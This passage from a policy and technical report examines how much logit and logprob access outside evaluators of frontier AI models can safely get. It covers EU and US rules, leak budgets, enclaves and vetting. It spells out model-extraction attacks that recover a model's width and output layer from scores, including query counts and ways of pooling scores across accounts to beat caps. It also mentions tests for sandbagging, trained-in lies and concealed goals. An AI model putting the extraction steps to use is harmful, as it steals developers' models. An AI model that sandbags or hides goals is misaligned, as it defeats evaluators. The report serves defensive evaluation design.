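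*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) treats sampling from a model, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it as separate kinds of access. According to Hurel and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager found little clarity about which functions would help researchers most. That is a good reason to match access to a particular test instead of asking for everything at once.

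Brundage and colleagues argue instead that auditors should be able to verify a company's claims without relying on its word, much as financial auditors do. They propose four assurance levels and place the best current practice at the lowest, AAL-1. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, which would give auditors more non-public information and have them examine more of the company. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

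Logprobs are a small part of what auditors lack for this purpose. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see training processes, governance records and how computing power is allocated, and to interview staff. A developer could return accurate logprobs for one model while using a more dangerous one internally, and an audit of the whole company would be more likely to find the second model.

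### How developers reply

Developers accept that outside testing is useful but want to limit access to what each test needs. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are ready for release or intended for the public. When an evaluation requires helpful-only models or confidential information, OpenAI provides them under strict security measures.

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting trade secrets such as training data and weights. It wants assessors to show they can handle privileged access securely before they receive it. For open-ended tests, it suggests that a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough.

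The forum also says that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that an exact repeat may require methods or infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share. Charnock and colleagues accept that staff with the right experience may be too busy to set up safeguards. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. They also recognise that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

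OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods instead of giving them the means to repeat the work. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate the worst harm a malicious user could cause with them. OpenAI considered those experiments too demanding for most outside groups, so it shared its results with outside reviewers and changed the final process in response to their recommendations. This saves money and protects secrets, but the reviewers depend on experiments that the developer chose and ran.

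These replies are stronger arguments against sharing weights than against sharing logprobs. Neither the forum's report nor OpenAI's two posts discuss logprobs, so they give no specific reason to withhold logprobs from a contracted evaluator. Sharing logprobs carries some risk, because an evaluator who collected enough of them could recover the model's output layer, but the developer would know who had made the queries.

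Hurel and colleagues rated such risks in workshops with AI developers, evaluators and security specialists, in a project that Google supported. They rated the risk of model theft as medium for access to a model's outputs, including logits, and high for read access to its weights and activations. They call these ratings indicative. The ratings do not show how much risk logits add to text, because they cover text, reasoning and logits together.

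### The European code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the EU code as a voluntary tool. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. They may also demonstrate compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's power to request access to models took effect on 2 August 2026.

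Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires "adequate access" for evaluation teams. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)" and chains of thought. It also includes the model versions with the fewest safety measures. The appendix does not use the word "logprobs", but they seem to count as a form of raw output.

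The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, which would favour evaluators, but "as appropriate" makes each item in this duty depend on the circumstances. A reasonable reading is that a developer should provide logits when a sound test needs them, for example to measure the probability of a rare harmful answer, and may withhold them when text outputs are enough. The Code does not specify whose view prevails if the developer and the evaluator disagree.

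Charnock and colleagues link their levels to the Code's three standards for appropriate measures: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They treat AL1 as the minimum that developers must provide, so on their reading the Code does not generally require logprobs.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. The periods reported for Claude and GPT models are shorter, but they don't prove that anyone broke the Code, because the Code allows the time to vary and other evaluators may have had longer.

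Appendix 3.5 extends the same access, information and time to independent external evaluators. A developer need not use them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. Evaluators must have suitable security and agree to protect confidential information. The developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which addresses the UK institute's concern about logging.

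Other parts of the Code support caution by requiring developers to consider the security risks of deeper access and protect against them. For unreleased models, Appendix 4.3 also calls for measures that make weights harder to steal, such as limits on the rate of output. A strict rate limit could hinder an evaluator who sees only text more than one who can read probabilities directly.

### American laws and the FRONTIER Act

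State laws in the US focus on publication, reporting and audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. Large developers must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these duties entitles an evaluator to logits or logprobs.

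Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor might need to query a model, but could also work from documents and interviews, so the audit requirement does not by itself guarantee access to logits.

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. The sponsors want to avoid rules that differ from state to state. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*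 reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan. The sponsors' summary, as Ripon Advance describes it, lists developers' duties but leaves open whether an auditor could demand logits.

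## Could graded or time-limited access serve both sides?

Graded access could serve both sides for many tests, because an evaluator can receive scores for a few fixed tokens without learning the model's width or its output layer. Time limits help much less, because an attacker with a fast connection can collect the scores needed in hours.

### A leak budget

Suppose an evaluator collects scores for the same m tokens at n positions, where a position is any point in a text at which the model predicts the next token. The scores form a matrix with n rows and m columns. The rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of rows or columns, and the rank lemma adds a third limit, the hidden dimension h:

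- for logits, the rank is at most the smallest of n, m and h
- for logprobs, the rank is at most the smallest of n, m and h + 1

The extra 1 is the single direction that converting logits to logprobs can add.

An outsider can measure the width by adding rows and columns until the rank stops growing, which takes slightly more than h of each. With fewer than h rows or fewer than h columns, the rank normally equals the smaller of the two numbers, so it doesn't show how wide the model is. In the toy model, whose width is 2, logprobs for pot and pan at a million positions form a matrix of rank 2, but logprobs for two tokens from a model 8,192 wide would also form a matrix of rank 2. Logprobs for all four tokens at four varied positions form a matrix of rank 3. A four-by-four matrix can have rank 4, so the lower rank reveals the width.

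Suppose an evaluator asks a large model 500 multiple-choice questions and receives logprobs for "A", "B", "C" and "D". The matrix of logprobs has 500 rows and 4 columns, so its rank is at most 4. An outsider can learn only that the model's width is at least 3, which was already known. Five million questions would reveal no more about the width, because the matrix would still have 4 columns.

With full distributions, by contrast, five documents of 2,000 tokens each provide 10,000 positions. If the model has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the evaluator receives 1.28 billion scores, and the rank of the matrix they form stops rising at 8,193. This reveals the width if the documents are varied enough, as Carlini and colleagues showed on LLaMA 65B. Because the matrix covers the whole vocabulary, it also reveals the output layer, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix.

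Four documents would provide only 8,000 positions, too few to determine the model's width exactly. But they would show that the width is at least 7,999, and anyone who knows that developers often choose powers of two would guess 8,192. A safe limit therefore has to be far below the width.

A developer could use this arithmetic to set a leak budget, which limits either the number of positions or the number of different tokens, depending on the test. A limit of 500 on either would hide the width of a model thousands of dimensions wide. Like the query cap described earlier, the limit should not depend on the model's real width. Limiting the number of requests is not enough, because an evaluator could send the five documents in only five requests.

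A single budget also has to cover every model version that shares the same output layer. If further training leaves that layer unchanged, an evaluator can combine scores from the old and new versions in one matrix, so the developer should not grant a fresh budget with each update.

Some information still leaks when evaluators stay within the budget. Full distributions at 500 positions reveal 500 of the 8,192 directions in the model's output space, or about 6%. The budget also offers no particular protection against distillation or the recovery of hidden prompts or facts about an image, all of which can be done with fewer scores or none.

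### Scores for changing tokens

The leak is harder to calculate when the scored token changes from one position to the next, as when an API returns the logprob of whichever token the model sampled or of each token in a supplied document. Most entries of the matrix are then missing. Each new position adds h unknowns but only one score, so scoring a document once leaves an attacker with more unknowns than before. Repeating a prompt is riskier because each different token fills in another missing entry in the same row.

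In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an attack that relies on this kind of repetition. It assumes an API that returns only the logprob of the sampled token and has no logit bias. They wrote prompts from unusual characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, because these make a model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. They sampled each prompt up to a million times at a temperature of 2, so that many different tokens appeared. Then they discarded prompts and tokens until the matrix of logprobs had no gaps, and used it to estimate the model's width.

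On 32 open models with widths from 576 to 4,096, the estimates were wrong by 23% on average. Four were exact and 12 were within 10%. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the largest budget was too small to reveal the full width of 4,096.

This qualifies the earlier conclusion that removing logit bias closes the known route. Removing it still closes the route to the output layer, which Ellis and colleagues did not recover, but a model's rough width can leak without logit bias. Estimating the width takes 100 billion to a trillion tokens per model. At $1 per million tokens, the median of about 400 billion would cost $400,000. The largest runs made about 20 billion requests, while an evaluator who takes 20 samples for each of 1,000 questions makes 20,000, so a generous cap on requests could easily block such runs without restricting the evaluator.

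Hiding every score would not keep a model's size completely secret. Ellis and colleagues also estimated the number of layers and the total number of parameters from how long a model takes to respond to long prompts. When the method was given the correct width, its errors averaged about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters. It is less reliable on unfamiliar server hardware and software, but it weakens the case for refusing evaluators scores just to hide a model's size.

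### What a deadline protects

Finding the width of OpenAI's babbage model took fewer than 4 million queries, which would take about 11 hours at 100 queries a second. Even at 10 queries a second, an evaluator with access for four weeks (20 business days) could send 24 million. A deadline alone would therefore not prevent the theft, and a short one would harm honest evaluators, who need time to design their tests and repeat failed runs.

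A cap on scores protects the model from the first day. If an evaluator may see full distributions at no more than 500 positions, the matrix built from them has rank at most 500, whether the evaluator takes a day or a year.

Deadlines help against stolen credentials. If a thief takes an evaluator's password at a random point in a four-week test, and the account closes on time, the thief has two weeks of access on average. An account that nobody closes could remain useful for years. If usage is also capped, the thief could use only what remains of the evaluator's allowance.

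The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the report by Hurel and colleagues in May 2026. The report treats stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose as separate risks, and rates both as medium for access to a model's outputs. It recommends controls including credentials that expire automatically, multifactor authentication and a search for dormant evaluation accounts.

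Time-limited access can conflict with replication. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep stable access to the same model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat a test. A developer could accommodate both by renewing accounts without resetting their budgets, since the evaluator keeps the scores it has already collected.

### A fixed list of tokens

The simplest graded design returns logprobs for a fixed list of perhaps 100 tokens, such as the letters A to E, the ten digits, "yes", "no", "true" and "false". An evaluator could use them to score multiple-choice questions with less noise, check calibration, see whether a model that answers wrongly still assigns the right option a higher probability, and average the confidence figures the model might have stated, weighted by probability.

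The rank of the matrix cannot exceed 100, however many questions the evaluator asks. The developer also reveals less about inputs and hidden prompts than it would with a long list, as the earlier image experiments suggest.

The design works only if users cannot alter the scores of hidden tokens. A bias or ban on a hidden token would change the visible probabilities and so reveal that token's probability, as the earlier bias of −1 on bowl did. The interface has to exclude biases and bans, and should probably also fix the temperature, because a new temperature changes how the visible scores depend on the hidden ones.

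For reasoning models, the developer could return these scores for the final answer but not the reasoning. The evaluator would still have to run the model many times, because each set of scores depends on one chain of thought. The evaluator also cannot use a fixed list to measure the probability of a sentence they supply.

### Statistics that the developer computes

A developer could send the result the evaluator would have calculated from the scores, instead of the scores themselves. For a test of training data, this might be one Min-K%++ value per document. For a rare-behaviour forecast, it might be the total logprob of a specified harmful answer. For the five documents in the earlier example, the developer would then send five numbers instead of 1.28 billion.

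Totals can still reveal individual scores. Subtracting a document's total from the total for the same document with one more token gives the last token's logprob, which makes the attack on prompt-token scores possible again. For a model with a width of 8,192, that attack would take roughly 67 million scores. A cap of 100,000 texts would stop it at about 0.15% of that number and still allow plenty of texts for a benchmark.

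The evaluator's main worry is whether to trust the result. An evaluator can check the developer's code by asking for the same statistic on an open-weight model and computing it independently. The evaluator can also compare the probabilities reported for the closed model's common answers with how often those answers appear. Neither check would expose a developer who ran correct code on a different model.

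The developer would also see the test, and could then train on the questions or adjust the model to suit the measure. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this as half of a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs to know something that the other wants to keep secret. They compare it to the Volkswagen case, in which cars recognised an emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

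Some evaluators already limit which test questions they expose to developers. The ARC-AGI team tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions from its reasoning benchmark because the questions would pass through OpenAI's API, and it held back a fully private set.

Several proposals for checking the developer's work do not solve this problem. According to Bucknall and colleagues, one 2023 design lets evaluators run many kinds of code on a private model, but only after the developer has read and approved the code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. These two designs would help with the substituted model, but they assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

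Letting the developer see more of the evaluator's method could make an audit more effective. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said that if they had known more about the method, they could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but suggest that giving evaluators more access and information would bring many of the same benefits with less loss of independence.

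### Rankings, noise and capped distributions

Long token rankings without probabilities are useful for one purpose, identifying a model. For Pythia 70M, a range of list lengths identified the model without exposing its output layer. Finlayson and colleagues found a similar trade-off on the much larger Olmo 3 8B. When they used lists of 4,096 tokens, equal to the model's width, the layer they reconstructed was less similar to the real one than a comparison model's layer was. This result does not apply to lists that include logprobs. Lists of several thousand logprobs would overlap heavily, so an attacker could build a complete matrix from the tokens they share.

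Long lists of scores also reveal more about the input. In the image experiments, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the top 66 to 82 output scores held very similar information to the same number of scores taken from inside the model, two from each layer. A developer who grants access to a long list may therefore reveal some of what internal access would show.

Adding noise to the reported scores distorts averages less than single answers. If a developer added independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each logprob, the average logprob over 1,000 questions would gain an error of only about 0.003, but a single probability of 0.80 could easily appear as 0.72 or 0.88. Noise is also a poor replacement for a cap, because an attacker with enough rows might still filter it out.

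Coarser scores may not be safer either. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) studied attacks that identify adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model to specialise it. Rounding the scores, returning fewer of them and slowing down queries left the measured leak essentially unchanged. Returning only a label reduced the attacker to guessing, but lowered the study's measure of usefulness by 0.167. The study tested adapters rather than a frontier model's output layer, so it gives reason not to assume that rounding works, but is weak evidence about how much the output layer would leak.

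With full distributions for up to 500 positions, an evaluator could study a few answers closely or run a Min-K%++ test on one 500-token passage. The ellipse check of a model's identity needs only one position, if the evaluator has a trusted record of the ellipse. The older check, based on the model's output space, would be impossible under this cap because it needs as many full outputs as the model's hidden width. Those same outputs reveal the width, so no cap can both allow this check and keep the width secret.

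### Enclaves and on-site work

A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, could hold the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions together, hide each from the other side, and release only an agreed result. An evaluator could then use full distributions in the calculation without taking them away. This would suit PRISM, the test that trains a copy of a model to show that a developer left a dataset out. The leak budget would still apply to whatever leaves the enclave.

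There is little published evidence. Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 proof of concept that could only run benchmarks and showed the evaluator the model's architecture but not its weights. An architecture normally includes the width, which the leak budget is meant to hide, so that version disclosed the width by design. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties had to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

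A neutral intermediary could do a similar job without special hardware. It would see everything, run the test and tell each side only what it needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to believe the intermediary was unbiased. The intermediary would also become an attractive target for thieves.

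On-site work is the most practical way to offer full logits, activations and further training together. The evaluator uses the developer's computers, and the weights never leave them. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including document review rooms, escorts, staff screening and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. If only reviewed results may leave the building, an evaluator could examine millions of scores but export just a few pages.

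Hosting an evaluator inside the company takes a great deal of staff time and exposes the evaluator's methods to the developer. An evaluator who spends months there may also come to depend on the staff's goodwill. This arrangement makes sense for tests that need activations, such as the search for lies trained into a model, but is excessive for a multiple-choice benchmark.

### Contracts, logging and vetting

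Bucknall and colleagues consider the conflict over logit access one of the easier ones to settle. They think thorough legal agreements could plausibly deal with the risk of theft, and software might one day recognise an extraction attack from its systematic pattern of queries. Charnock and colleagues judge that access level AL2, which includes logprobs, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The leak budget supports this for short lists of logprobs, but not for logprobs over the whole vocabulary, which their definition of AL2 does not exclude.

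Hurel and colleagues propose the fullest set of controls, including an interface limited to the agreed test, reviews of query patterns, a ban on storing data in a form suited to distillation, and an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. The developer and evaluator would do most of this work jointly. The proposals are based on the judgement of 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call for data from real evaluations to test the risk ratings.

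Reviewing query patterns conflicts with the evaluator's wish for privacy. A developer could enforce a leak budget without reading the test, since the server only has to count scored positions and record which token IDs it has returned, and can then delete the prompts and answers. This would fit the European code's limits on storing test data, though the evaluator would still have to trust the developer to delete the data.

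Vetted access has been tried before, with mixed results. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and someone published the complete weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The approval process did nothing to limit the damage after the leak. If Meta had instead offered access through a capped interface, a careless or dishonest researcher could have leaked only the scores they had received so far.

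Two later arrangements kept the model on the developer's servers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, gives vetted security researchers more permissive models for defensive work. Hurel and colleagues note that it does not extend to other kinds of evaluation. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of the filters' design, known weaknesses and the scores they assign. Developers have therefore shared sensitive scores with chosen testers, although the scores came from the filters and not the language model. Neither arrangement tested whether an output layer could be stolen.

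### Matching the access to the test

The table gives the least access that should be enough for each kind of test. The first five rows assume that the model answers without reasoning first.

| Test | Access that should be enough | What limits the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice scores and calibration | Logprobs for a fixed list of tokens | The list is much shorter than the width |
| Signs of the right answer in suspected sandbagging | Logprobs for a fixed list of tokens | The list is much shorter than the width |
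| Scores for full written answers | One total per answer, computed by the developer | A cap on the number of texts |
| Probability of a specified harmful answer | One total per answer, computed by the developer | A cap on the number of texts |
| Monitoring a model for changes | Logprobs for a fixed list, on varied prompts | The list is much shorter than the width |
| Training-data tests on single texts | One statistic per text, computed by the developer or in an enclave | A cap on the number of texts |
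| Proof that a developer left data out | Full distributions inside an enclave or on site | Only the result leaves |
| Identifying a model from its outputs | A ranking of moderate length, or a signed hardware record | The ranking carries no probabilities |
| Trained-in lies | Activations, on site or in an enclave | Only reviewed results leave |
| Concealed goals | Control over the conversation format | No scores leave |
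| Long agent tasks | Text, reasoning and many repeated runs | No scores leave |

No published work has tried most of these pairings on a closed frontier model. The rank calculation is solid, but some other claims are inferences. For example, the value of a fixed list for monitoring is inferred from experiments that used the top few tokens, which can differ from the tokens on the list.

### Collusion, favouritism and outsiders

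Several evaluators could get around a per-evaluator limit by pooling their scores, and one attacker could do so by opening several accounts. If each evaluator may see full distributions at 500 positions, 17 of them could combine 8,500 positions, enough to find a model width of 8,192. To prevent this, a developer would have to divide one budget among all evaluators, which would leave little for each, or restrict full distributions to enclaves and on-site work.

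If each evaluator could choose four tokens, about 2,050 of them would have to work together, all using the same 8,200 or so prompts. If everyone receives the same list of 100 tokens, pooling results achieves nothing, because the combined matrix still has 100 columns. This is the strongest argument for a common list. A common list also removes the need to track users across accounts, which avoids the privacy risks of tracking.

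Vetting creates a different problem because it lets the developer choose its critics. Bucknall and colleagues point out that external evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline the evaluation. They suggest an independent body could accredit evaluators, and cite Article 92(2) of the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Accreditation would make it harder for a developer to reject a critic on a pretext. It could also favour large organisations, since hardware keys, staff screening and security assessments are expensive for a small university group.

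Independent researchers who cannot obtain enclaves, on-site rooms or special contracts could still benefit from the common list. A developer could offer it on the public API because its protection doesn't depend on who uses it. It would expose less than the top-20 lists that Google and OpenAI have sold to ordinary customers.

The developer would still have reasons to hesitate. A rival could use the scores to copy a model's judgements in classification or grading, where the answer is often a single token and its probability carries most of the information. Ordinary rate limits would slow this, though, and the rival could already estimate the larger probabilities by repeated sampling where the API allows it. Researchers who want to score whole documents would still lack access unless the developer also offered capped totals to the public, and an attacker with thousands of accounts could get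 around that cap.
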